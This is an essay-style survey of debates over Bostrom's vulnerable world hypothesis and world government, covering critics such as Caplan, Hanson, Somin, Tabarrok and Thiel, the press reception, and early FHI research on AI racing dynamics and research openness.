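Caplan thought people should put numbers on such fears. He estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
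| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The 0.1% figure follows almost by definition, because a totalitarian world government could hardly coexist with two hundred independent countries. The 25% figure is more informative. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, so this is roughly his estimate of the chance that a democratic one would decay into lasting tyranny.

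Caplan's numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If a single country would bring a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of a single country can be at most 20%. Yet he also wrote that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries, perhaps through regional unions modelled on the European Union. If "likely" means more than half, the overall risk should be above 12.5%. He could reconcile the two by saying that many world governments would leave their member countries partly independent, and so would not count as a single country.

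Caplan admitted that all of these figures are guesses, but he argued that this was no reason to take social disasters less seriously than asteroids. When the book appeared, he told readers of Econlib (2008) that a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people thought. He also suggested that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction.

Caplan concluded that people who want the world to unite against catastrophe should consider whether unification is the greater threat. The investor Peter Thiel later voiced a similar fear. Caplan accepted that if humanity is doomed without drastic action, a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil. But he thought the history of totalitarianism showed that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems had turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time.

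### Rot, suicide and a closed frontier

Hanson worried that even a world government nobody would call totalitarian might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he compared things that decay with age to things that keep improving. Large computer programs decay because each hurried change makes their parts more dependent on one another, until it is easier to write a new program from scratch. Legal codes, companies and empires seem to decay in a similar way. Industries and ecosystems keep improving because new firms and species replace those that fail. A world government might be more like a company than an industry, and there would be nobody outside it to start a replacement.

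Hanson posed this as a question about world government and suggested that a simple, modular one might rot less. He later cited a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that the risk of collapse rose with age over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. That pattern is less alarming than the endless decay of software. Hanson also noted that officials in different countries already copy one another's policies on medicine, finance and nuclear power, so some of the harm could arrive without a formal world government.

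His second worry was that a united world might destroy itself on purpose. Overcoming Bias' *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* starts with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in the first month the mood is suicidal. To live 83 years, this person must survive about a thousand months. For even a 50% chance of that, the monthly risk must be below about 1 in 1,440. Hanson thought people manage it partly because their minds are divided, and the part that wants to die rarely wins a majority.

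Dividing a mind into independent parts can make suicide much less likely. If there were ten parts, each with a one in ten chance of being suicidal in a given month, at least six would be suicidal together only about once in 6,800 months. However, a world government could also have parts that disagree, such as parties, courts and provinces. Hanson's argument works best if a shared world culture makes all of them change their minds together.

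Several Overcoming Bias readers objected. One pointed out that a new mood has to last for years before it controls a legislature. Another said that war is the main cause of mass death and that a world government would end it. A third mentioned the Xhosa of southern Africa. Many Xhosa killed their cattle in 1856 and 1857 because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands then starved. This example rather supports Hanson, because the belief did not spread to other peoples and so the disaster stayed local.

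Hanson's third worry was that a world government would forbid people to settle other stars. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that it would have a good reason to do so, because the colonists' descendants might return, strange and powerful, to contest control of Earth. Once the government had no new technology left to discover, it would need only to keep control, not to be flexible or inventive. Hanson called such a ban the biggest future obstacle to humanity's spread, bigger than a catastrophe from which no civilization ever recovered.

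This seems to conflict with the argument about rot, since a decaying government should eventually lose control of its spaceports. Hanson answered that a new world civilization would follow the old one and move in the same direction, until one became stable. That might take many attempts, and some ships could leave during any gap between civilizations.

A government could also let the ships go but keep control of them, as Bostrom had suggested doing with colonists who wanted to obey a singleton's basic laws. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) revives this approach, using superintelligent surveillance of space settlement to prevent "galactic anarchy". Hanson had thought permanent control of distant colonies unlikely because it would be extremely hard to maintain.

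### Extreme cases and competent governments

In his 2018 reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that Bostrom had passed quickly over the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because they were already well known. Hanson answered that scholars already knew many advantages of stronger governance too. He argued that if it was worth searching for new advantages in strange future scenarios, it was worth searching just as hard for new drawbacks, and he offered collective suicide as one he had found.

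He doubted that either search would settle the matter, since extreme cases can point either way. He added that existing institutions respond especially badly to extreme scenarios, citing the policy response to nanotechnology as an example. He concluded that people should first improve how governments make decisions. In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, he had predicted that the world would probably try a stronger government soon, that it would promise too much, and that many people would vow "never again". He thought even supporters of world government should not be eager for the first attempt.

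Hanson had his own plan for better decisions, a form of government he called "futarchy". As Hanson explains in *Futarchy*, citizens would vote on values but bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health and leisure. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise it. The procedure for a proposed new tax might go like this:

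1. One market trades bets on what the welfare score will be in ten years if the tax becomes law. If it does not become law, everyone gets their money back.
2. Another market trades bets on the score without the tax, and refunds everyone if the tax does become law.
3. Suppose traders expect a score of 104 with the tax and 101 without it. The difference is clear, so the tax becomes law.
4. Ten years later, officials measure the score and pay the winners.

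People who know little about taxes would tend to stay out of the market or lose their money, so prices should reflect what the best-informed traders believe. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) worked through thirty-three problems with the design.

Futarchy does not assess whether the values it serves are good, and Hanson came to see this as a danger. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he admitted that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a world government that is good at reaching its goals but has bad ones. Present forms of government work so poorly on a large scale that a world government built on them probably would not last, but one run by futarchy might. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy, it could stop rivals very effectively while its population, though comfortable, shrank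 towards extinction.

Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* that he opposed big government mainly because governments are not very competent, not on moral principle. A competent form of government would therefore lead to much more government, and to less of the competition between societies that he values. This conclusion was awkward for Hanson because he invented futarchy and still saw it as the most promising way to keep civilization from declining, provided people gave it the right goal. His advice to improve governance first is therefore less safe than it sounds.

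### Exit and redundancy

Ilya Somin's objections apply even to a fairly ordinary democratic world government. He favours free trade and nearly open borders, and in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) he opposed a world state for much the same reason. People can often leave a bad government, but they could not emigrate from a world government. Somin calls leaving "foot voting" and thinks it works better than the ballot, because one vote almost never changes an election, whereas a family that emigrates does change the laws it lives under. The family also has a reason to learn about the new laws before moving.

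In a later version for the Cato Institute, Somin conceded that a world government might make it easier to move between its provinces, but he noted that many states restrict movement even within their own borders. He expected voters, who often know little about their own country's policies, to know even less about other countries' policies. He also argued that a tyranny with the only nuclear weapons could use them on a rebellious city without fear of retaliation.

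Somin illustrated the danger with a democratic world government that has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its chance of becoming one within a century is 63%, not the 37% he gave, which is the chance that it stays democratic. The correction helps his case, but he does not show in the essay that 1% is the right figure.

He also argued that the world can manage without such a government. A handful of powers produce most greenhouse gases, and each is big enough to know that an agreement would collapse if it cheated. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer in this way. But an arms race can trap even two governments, and if a weapon is easy to make, a single uncooperative country may endanger everyone.

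In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) attacked the assumption that global threats need global governance, which he thought rested on little more than the repetition of the word "global". In the biblical story, people who remember the Flood build a tower to keep themselves safe, and God scatters them, which Lerner thought was good for them. He argued that separate nations avoid groupthink, provide redundancy and answer more clearly to their citizens. He also argued that a world ruler with "a crusading faith to save Mankind" would threaten humanity more than separate nations do.

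His most useful point is that whether having several countries act separately makes humanity safer depends on the threat. If three countries each have an independent 80% chance of deflecting an asteroid, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, so separate programmes are valuable. But if each country runs a laboratory with a 1% chance of releasing a germ that would kill everyone, the chance of a release is almost 3%, and each additional laboratory raises that chance.

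### Antidotes and the state that looks for black balls

Tabarrok, in his 2022 essay "Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world", accepted for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, but still thought a global surveillance state would probably make things worse, for three reasons. First, it would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would suppress even harmless inventions if they might create rivals. Second, it would want powerful weapons and AI for itself, so it would look for black balls. Third, a government that can solve a problem does not always do so. Economists have long regarded farm subsidies as wasteful, but almost every country pays them because a small group of voters benefits.

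He preferred to look for antidotes. If the urn held one weapon and one defence, people would draw the weapon first half the time if they drew one at a time, but never if they drew both together. Faster progress would also shorten any dangerous gap between a weapon and its defence. With a 5% chance of disaster each year, civilization has a 36% chance of surviving a gap of twenty years and a 60% chance of surviving one of ten.

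Readers replied that a defence must be deployed as well as discovered. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until the late 1970s. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The argument also assumes that every weapon has an affordable antidote, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Some readers complained that Tabarrok had treated Bostrom's analysis as a plan. Tabarrok answered that he knew Bostrom had given only a pro tanto reason for surveillance, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh. He said he rejected that reason too, because he believed a panopticon would be a bad idea even if existential risk were the only thing that mattered.

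### One government or ten societies

One of Hanson's readers applied a yearly human suicide rate of about 13 in 100,000 to a world government and calculated that it had a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years. There is no particular reason to expect governments to die at the same rate as people, but the calculation is a good way to compare one government with many. Suppose each independent society has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of ruining itself permanently.

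| Arrangement | Chance that someone survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| One world government | 37% |
| Ten societies, with each failure staying local | 99% |
| Ten societies, with any failure killing everyone | less than 1 in 20,000 |

The first figure is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000. Each of the ten societies has the same 37% chance of surviving, so the chance that all ten perish separately is 0.63 to the tenth power, or about 1%. If one society's failure is enough to kill everyone, people survive only if none of the ten fails, and the chance of that is 0.37 to the tenth power.

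In more realistic, intermediate cases, some failures stay local and others kill everyone. Ten societies then do better than one government as long as fewer than about 15% of failures kill everyone. Hanson and Bostrom can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which failures they have in mind. Hanson's examples are mostly decay, stagnation and mass delusion, which borders can contain, while Bostrom's are mostly germs, nuclear war and runaway machines, which cross borders easily.

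Both local and global failures are possible, and the mixture may change. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies that new technology will make more failures global, at least until people find defences. Settlements around distant stars would make many failures local again, which is one reason Hanson objects so strongly to a government that would forbid them.

Bostrom could also argue that a single world government would be less likely to ruin itself than each of ten rivals, because it would have nobody to race against. If its yearly risk were 1 in 100,000, it would have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if Hanson is right about rot and the risk is 1 in 2,000, the chance is less than 1%. The risk could also fall over time. If it started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every thousand years as the government learned from its mistakes, the government would have an 87% chance of lasting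 forever. Hanson would ask how it could learn with no other societies to learn from.

A singleton that controlled only the most dangerous weapons could also leave countries free to compete over taxes, schools and laws, and people free to move between them. This would meet many of Somin's objections. However, he doubts that the limits on its power would hold, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises.

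James Hughes accused fellow transhumanists of noticing only the harm that governments do. In IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, he argued that life without a government in Somalia affected the average person more than Stalin's worst excesses did. That comparison is doubtful, and a world of many states is not much like Somalia, which had no working state. But he was right that deaths caused by a failure to cooperate also count, even if no government ordered them.

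Bostrom replied to Caplan in correspondence, which Caplan reported in a footnote. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does, because a country that made a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could otherwise use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible. He expected modern communications to spread any such breakthrough before the country that made it could take over the world, much as Hanson expected AI companies to copy one another's improvements. If they are wrong about that, a divided world may still come under a single ruler, and keeping it divided would only affect who that is.

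## How the press, the public and political opponents received the 2019 paper

Hanson and Caplan knew Bostrom's work well and argued with it as colleagues. A much larger audience heard of the vulnerable world hypothesis through headlines, a podcast and a TED talk. A working draft was circulating by November 2018, a year before *Global Policy* published the paper, so most early coverage was about the draft.

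### The draft and its first readers

One of the first articles about the paper was Kelsey Piper's in Vox, *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves* (2018). It had appeared by 19 November, when Hanson added a note to his Overcoming Bias critique saying that Vox had quoted from the critique. The article's title goes further than Bostrom did. He argued that continued invention may at some point expose civilization to devastation, not that the danger is already greater than ever. Hanson doubted that anyone had data showing that the danger was rising.

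Some readers on the EA Forum were more worried about future press coverage. In the thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one of them thought Bostrom clearly meant the passage on the High-tech Panopticon as an extreme hypothetical, but that it "seems destined to be picked up" by the media as a policy recommendation because he also estimated the panopticon's cost and benefits. The reader suggested making the passage "a bit more dry and boring".

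The published paper still has the freedom tag, the freedom officers and the price of $140. Bostrom may have softened one phrase. A reader quoted "preemptive assassination" from the draft, but the published text has "preemptive incarceration" in its discussion of people who seem likely to destroy a city.

Another reader had also feared that the panopticon would become too memorable, but worried slightly less after seeing hardly any coverage except a nuanced report in the *Financial Times*. The first reader thought Piper's article was nuanced too.

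### Spring 2019

On 18 March 2019 the American writer Sam Harris released a podcast interview with Bostrom, *Will We Destroy the Future?* (Harris, 2019). The episode summary lists about ten topics, including "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'". This merges two points from the paper, in which Bostrom wrote that people might need a surveillance system on standby and used "turnkey totalitarianism" to describe the danger of building one.

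The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) followed on 16 April. It listed four ways to protect civilization, called them "terrifying", and joked that all humanity had to do was stop Google, agree on morals, create a surveillance state and establish a one-world government. The joke treats four separate options as one programme. Bostrom had rejected a general halt to technology and thought that changing people's motives would achieve little. The Next Web also said that most of the balls drawn from the urn so far were grey, whereas Bostrom wrote that they were mostly white. This small error makes him sound gloomier about technology than he is. The article later notes that he "isn't endorsing the view as correct".

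Two days later the website Inverse called stronger global governance and the freedom tag "a chilling set of proposals". On 22 April BillK (2019) copied passages from the Inverse article into a post, *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, on the extropians' mailing list, where Bostrom had defended the idea of a singleton in 1998. BillK neither attacked nor endorsed the proposals, and added only a question about the absence of any sign of alien civilizations: "Another reason for the Great Silence?" BillK did not say whether aliens might have drawn a black ball and perished, or survived under governments that never let anyone leave, as Hanson feared humanity might.

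In the passages that BillK copied, Inverse reported that if each tag cost $140, fitting everyone with one would cost less than 1% of world GDP. This was a mistake, because Bostrom's $140 was the cost of monitoring one person for a year. A reader of Inverse could easily have thought that humanity would pay only once rather than every year.

### Bostrom and Anderson on stage

In the same week, Bostrom discussed the paper at the TED conference in Vancouver with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Anderson began by doubting that an easy nuclear bomb had ever been a real possibility. He argued that if nuclear explosions were easy to start, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replied that some things, such as a stack of ten blocks, are easy to make on purpose but hardly ever form by chance. This is a good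 reply, since most weapons need somebody to assemble them.

Anderson also disliked the urn because it suggested that the future was already settled. Bostrom defended a weak form of technological determinism. He said that people who keep inventing will eventually draw every ball, and that no society is likely to have both flint axes and jet planes, but that people still choose how to use what they invent. A reader in the EA Forum thread had made a similar objection more precisely, proposing that each ball drawn can change the colour of those still inside. For example, a century of medical progress has made a future man-made plague less dangerous. Bostrom made a similar point on stage, suggesting that the urn might also contain "golden balls" that protect against black ones, though he did not know which would come out first.

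Anderson wanted more restrictions on technology than Bostrom did. Bostrom said a general halt to technological development was neither feasible nor desirable. Anderson answered that "move fast and break things" had not worked out well, and that he did not want a DNA printer in every home and school laboratory. He thought countries should start negotiating strict rules, as they had for nuclear weapons. Bostrom "totally" agreed about DNA, and suggested that four or five places in the world could make it for everyone else.

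When Bostrom and Anderson reached surveillance, Bostrom described the necklace with its cameras and joked that "to make it go down better" one could call it the freedom tag. The audience laughed, and he immediately added that there were "huge problems and risks". Anderson, rather than Bostrom, made the historical case for global governance. He said that people had centralised power whenever technology made them more dangerous to one another, and might have to do so again. Bostrom agreed that political organisation had grown in scale, but stressed the "massive risks" of both global governance and mass surveillance. He said he was only pointing out that they might turn out to be the only ways to survive a black ball.

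Anderson finally asked how likely it was that "we're doomed". Bostrom joked that individuals seemed "doomed anyway", because they age. He gave no probability for civilization, since the answer would depend on what counts as devastation, and called himself a "frightened optimist".

TED released the video that December as *How civilization could destroy itself -- and 4 ways we could prevent it* (TED, 2019). The description begins with the claim that humanity "is on its way to creating a 'black ball'". But when Anderson had asked Bostrom whether there was a black ball in humanity's future, he answered, "It's hard to say", though he thought there might well be several.

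### Three summaries against the text

| Summary | What Bostrom wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity" (BillK) | Surveillance of everyone "may thus be necessary" if mass destruction becomes easy | Accurate, because "may" leaves room for the condition |
| "4 ways we could prevent it" (TED) | Only policing and global governance offer general protection | Simplified |
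| "predicts the rise of super villains" (The Next Web) | Whether the hypothesis is true is "an open question" | Wrong |

The last headline is also wrong because arms races, pollution and laboratory accidents can devastate a civilization without anyone acting out of malice.

Leaving out the condition matters because Bostrom considered the strength of his case for surveillance roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. By that rule, someone who thinks the hypothesis is 10% likely to be true has about a ninth as much reason to favour surveillance as someone who thinks it is 90% likely.

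Some of Bostrom's defenders, in correcting misreadings of the paper, have made his claim sound narrower than it is. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, one reader said that Bostrom was "frequently misread" and had claimed only that surveillance would be necessary against a germ able to kill billions after a single release. Bostrom's claim is conditional, but the condition is much broader than that. In the box of policy implications that opens the paper, he considers any discovery that "suddenly democratizes mass destruction". He writes that to have a general capacity to deal with such discoveries, civilization would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the discovery is made.

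### Extreme measures and democratic consent

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, were more worried about the field that produced the paper. In *Democratising Risk* (2024, first circulated in 2021), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. By this they mean the combined beliefs that people should explore posthuman ways of living, that the best future contains as much well-being as possible, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

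Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may still be correct, but they argue that a small group backed by rich donors, which governments have begun consulting, should not decide for everyone which risks are worth taking.

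They also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. They cite Bostrom's paper as an example, describing it as an argument that extreme surveillance and policing are needed, which an authoritarian state might then take over. They propose separating the study of catastrophes from any one theory of what makes the future valuable, and letting ordinary citizens deliberate about the policies.

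A reader replied that this misrepresented Bostrom, who had said he was unsure whether the hypothesis was true and had listed the dangers of surveillance himself. Cremer and Kemp's side answered that his intentions mattered less than how readers would understand him. Bostrom had published the paper in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had ended a popular version by advising people with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilise civilization. Turnkey totalitarianism had been the centrepiece of his interviews with Harris and at TED, and there was also a German book.

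Some of this is correct. Bostrom's closing advice was not part of a thought experiment, and he repeated it for a general audience. The advice is addressed to "one" in the academic paper and to "you" in *How Vulnerable is the World?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021), an adaptation for the magazine *Aeon*. But both versions advise only that the reader "consider" such changes, not make them. The claim about the interviews is weaker. The phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" does not occur in the Amara transcript of the TED conversation, in which Bostrom made a point of mentioning the risks, and it is one of about ten topics in Harris's summary. A German edition shows only that a publisher expected German readers to buy it.

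Another participant made the fairer complaint that such a text cannot be both philosophy, which may speculate boldly, and a guide to policy, which needs much more care about how people could misuse it. He or she wanted Bostrom either to replace the policy box with a warning that the paper was philosophy, or to discuss the real history of totalitarian surveillance at length. Bostrom's brief treatment of the downsides may be reasonable among philosophers, who can supply the opposing case themselves, but an official who reads only the box will not find that case there.

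The paper supports Cremer and Kemp's point about consent better than their own sentence about it does. Bostrom limited his case for preventive policing to acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. Almost everyone opposes blowing up a city, but that does not mean almost everyone would agree to wear a camera to prevent it. Bostrom also wrote that the hypothesis does not by itself require governments to stabilise the world by "fully legitimate means".

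The complaint about unrepresentative values does not fit this paper well, because one need not be a transhumanist or a utilitarian to want to prevent the death of 15% of humanity. Democracy might also be less of a safeguard than Cremer and Kemp hope. If Bostrom is right that the public would demand drastic measures after losing a few cities, a vote held then would probably approve them. This is an argument for holding public deliberation early, while people are calm, which would also fit Bostrom's view that the decision cannot wait for an emergency.

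### Thiel on Armageddon and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, used Bostrom's paper in a theory about the end of the world. He explained the theory in an interview recorded on 8 October for the Hoover Institution (2024), a think tank at Stanford. The host, Peter Robinson, read out a sentence from the paper on the need for effective global governance. He added some examples of his own ("nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats") and dropped the word "reliably", but kept the main meaning. Neither he nor Thiel mentioned that the sentence comes from a passage on why surveillance alone cannot stop states from fighting, or that Bostrom gave no overall verdict on global governance.

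Thiel's argument runs as follows:

1. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who appears before the end of the world. Thiel thinks the word can mean a person, a type of person or a system, and he associates it with a single state that rules everyone.
2. Two novels from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, describe such a ruler but have a "plot hole". They never properly explain why the world submits to him.
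3. Since 1945 there has been an explanation, because people fear weapons that could destroy everything. A 1946 film about the atomic bomb offered them "one world or none".
4. Frightened people will accept a world state and total surveillance in exchange for "peace and safety", a phrase Thiel takes from the New Testament.
5. People who worry about existential risk play down the danger of a world state because they see it as the solution to the other dangers. One should therefore worry about it more.

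His reasons for fearing such a state are mostly secular. There would be "no check" on it and no place outside it, and its taxes would be high because nobody could move away. He compared it to "East Germany with no escape". Somin makes much the same case without the theological arguments.

Thiel is right that fear can make people accept powers they would normally refuse, and Bostrom expected the same in his scenario of ruined cities. But history since 1945 fits the argument badly. Governments and voters feared nuclear war for decades, yet the Baruch plan failed, two armed blocs formed, and the number of independent states later grew. Bostrom used the same history to argue that fear would probably not produce enough cooperation in time. Thiel needs to explain why the next fear would produce so much more. He might point to how quickly governments confined their populations in 2020, although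 each acted separately.

In the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel said that Bostrom's view would require authorities to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". This is close to the paper, in which Bostrom wrote that the police in his High-tech Panopticon could watch everything people typed. Thiel also said that Bostrom's solution would "force people to not have too diverse a set of views". He seems to have treated diverse motives, which Bostrom described as a feature of the present world, as something Bostrom wanted to abolish. Bostrom had little hope of changing motives, and he counted the persecution of unpopular beliefs among the dangers of surveillance.

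The third claim is that people neglect the danger of a world state. The general public may, but Bostrom did not. He included two kinds of bad world government in his first list of existential risks and later published Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. Even if the danger were neglected, that would not make it the greater one. If a thousand people work on preventing catastrophes and ten on preventing world tyranny, one more person makes a bigger difference to the smaller group, but this doesn't show which disaster is more likely.

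### The legionnaires

Thiel developed the theory in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and recordings soon leaked. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who "argue for world government to stop science".

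This description of Bostrom is nearly backwards. He wrote that strong policing and global governance would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even in a vulnerable world. At TED he said that with both in place, people could draw every ball from the urn and "benefit greatly". Thiel had told the Hoover Institution that a society without growth would turn nasty and totalitarian, and Bostrom would agree that stagnation is dangerous. They differ about whether a world authority would allow progress once it existed. Tabarrok argued that it would suppress any invention that might create rivals, which is a better reason for doubt than anything in the lectures about Luddites.

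Reason, a libertarian magazine, found Thiel's lectures "surprisingly libertarian". It compared his warning to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs's account of how governments expand during emergencies. Thiel named tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions among the features of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that it had become hard to hide one's money. But Reason also reported that he mocked "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the Cold War CIA, which he described as a "rogue thing" that could do bad things because the communists were so much worse. He offered no formula for resisting the Antichrist and told his listeners to think for themselves.

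Reason's reading is convincing on the fear of a world state. Higgs's theory is also easier to test than Thiel's, because it predicts that governments keep some of the powers they gain in each crisis, whether or not a world state forms.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes for the business magazine *Fortune* how the theory later developed. After the leak, Thiel published a first essay in the religious journal *First Things*, written with Sam Wolfe. He repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and followed them with a second essay, again with Wolfe. In it, the Antichrist resembles a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics, harmonises regulations between countries and justifies his authority by appealing to existential risk. His helpers do not know what they are doing. Thiel and Wolfe gave the theologian Hans Küng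 as a real example of this ambition, because he hoped that dialogue between religions would lead to a shared global ethic and so to peace.

Küng had no army or inspectors, so he is a poor example of a danger that depends on overwhelming power. The essay's portrait of him is still useful in one respect, because most fictional tyrants are openly cruel, while a permanent world government might well begin with sincere people who have persuaded everyone that they are needed.

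### The Palantir objection

Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells software that governments use to combine and search large collections of data. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find this technology useful. Lichtenberg made a related objection, that the Antichrist of the essays resembles "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel". In his theory, Thiel condemns the rules that would constrain his companies. He also closes the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of an AI law with someone who thinks the people who wrote it are serving the Antichrist.

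Thiel's financial interest does not make his argument false, and Lichtenberg accepts that he may be sincere. Someone who owned no shares could make the same case against a world state, and Somin and Caplan have made it. The remark about closing the debate is more damaging. Thiel presented his theory as a way to get people to ask hard questions, and told the Hoover Institution that he wanted a third way between Armageddon and a world state. Most possible third ways are limited agreements, such as treaties on particular weapons or outside tests of AI systems. If each of these counts as a step towards the Antichrist, few options remain.

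Douthat's point holds whatever Thiel's motives are. On Thiel's own account, a permanent tyranny needs both frightened people and the means to watch them. He blames Bostrom and the others for the fear, but software like Palantir's helps provide the means of surveillance. Thiel could reply that Palantir serves national governments, and that a strong United States prevents a world state from forming. He does see America as the natural candidate for the *katechon*, the power that in Christian tradition holds back the Antichrist, but according to Reason he also sees it as the natural candidate for the Antichrist. Better tools for analysing what people do would help the American government in either role.

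## From theory to AI governance research at the Future of Humanity Institute

By the time Thiel gave his lectures, much of the work that had grown out of Bostrom's institute was about narrower questions than world government. Researchers were studying how rival laboratories behave in a race, what they should publish and how outsiders could check their work. This research began with a short mathematical model.

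### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. If µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
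3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works. At a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

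Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what it knows and what the other teams are doing.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has a capability of 1.2.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety. When a team lowers its safety level (s) a little, its chance of winning rises, and this gain is worth se/µ per unit of safety given up. The loss is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, and with n teams its chance of winning is 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), which is 1 here.

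If each team knows only its own capability, the formula gives a safety level of half that number. A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

If both know everything, the highest safety level A can choose and still be sure of winning is 0.4, the size of its lead. If A chose 0.5, B could cut its safety to 0.05 and win by 1.15 to 1.1. B would do this, because a 5% chance of success is better than losing. A therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

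Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in the top row because cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the team faces the extra danger only if it wins. With more rivals, that happens one time in five instead of one time in two.

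Neither result always holds. If B's capability were only 0.4, A could safely take every precaution once it knew how far ahead it was. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 10, the risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to about 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

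Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams and reducing enmity between them. Halving enmity in the two-team example cuts the risk from 33% to 19% if teams know their own capabilities, and from 42% to 23% if they know everyone's.

The model shows how a race could make careful people reckless, but not how likely that is. The perfect safety of ignorant teams is also fragile, since their risk jumps to 50% at µ = 1. More importantly, the teams cannot make agreements. A real agreement would need inspectors, who might have to find out how capable each team is. Ending a race could therefore require the same knowledge that makes an unregulated race worse. Armstrong and colleagues touched on this in a footnote, warning that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

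### What laboratories should publish

OpenAI started in December 2015 with a promise to share its research. Elon Musk, one of its founders, hoped that if everyone had powerful AI, no small group could dominate the rest. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom doubted that this would make the world safer.

His main worry was that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computers and data separate the leader from the others. Suppose a team needs six more months to make a finished AI controllable. With a year's lead, it can take that time, but with a month's lead, it could do so only by letting a less careful team overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

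Bostrom separated the control problem from the "political problem" of how to ensure that whoever the AI empowers uses it for the common good. He found it attractive that openness would make a small group less likely to capture the future. But openness would also make a singleton less likely, and he thought the absence of one "might be catastrophic" because some later technology might make destruction much easier than defence. He treated these as separate effects because a singleton could act for many people. He judged that, on balance, the political effects of openness would increase existential risk.

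He was also unconvinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species. And if laboratories share their code, their AIs may all have the same flaw.

Bostrom thought outsiders could be especially useful for AI safety, because people can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He therefore favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and governance, but was more wary of sharing code and scientific ideas in the last stages of the AI race.

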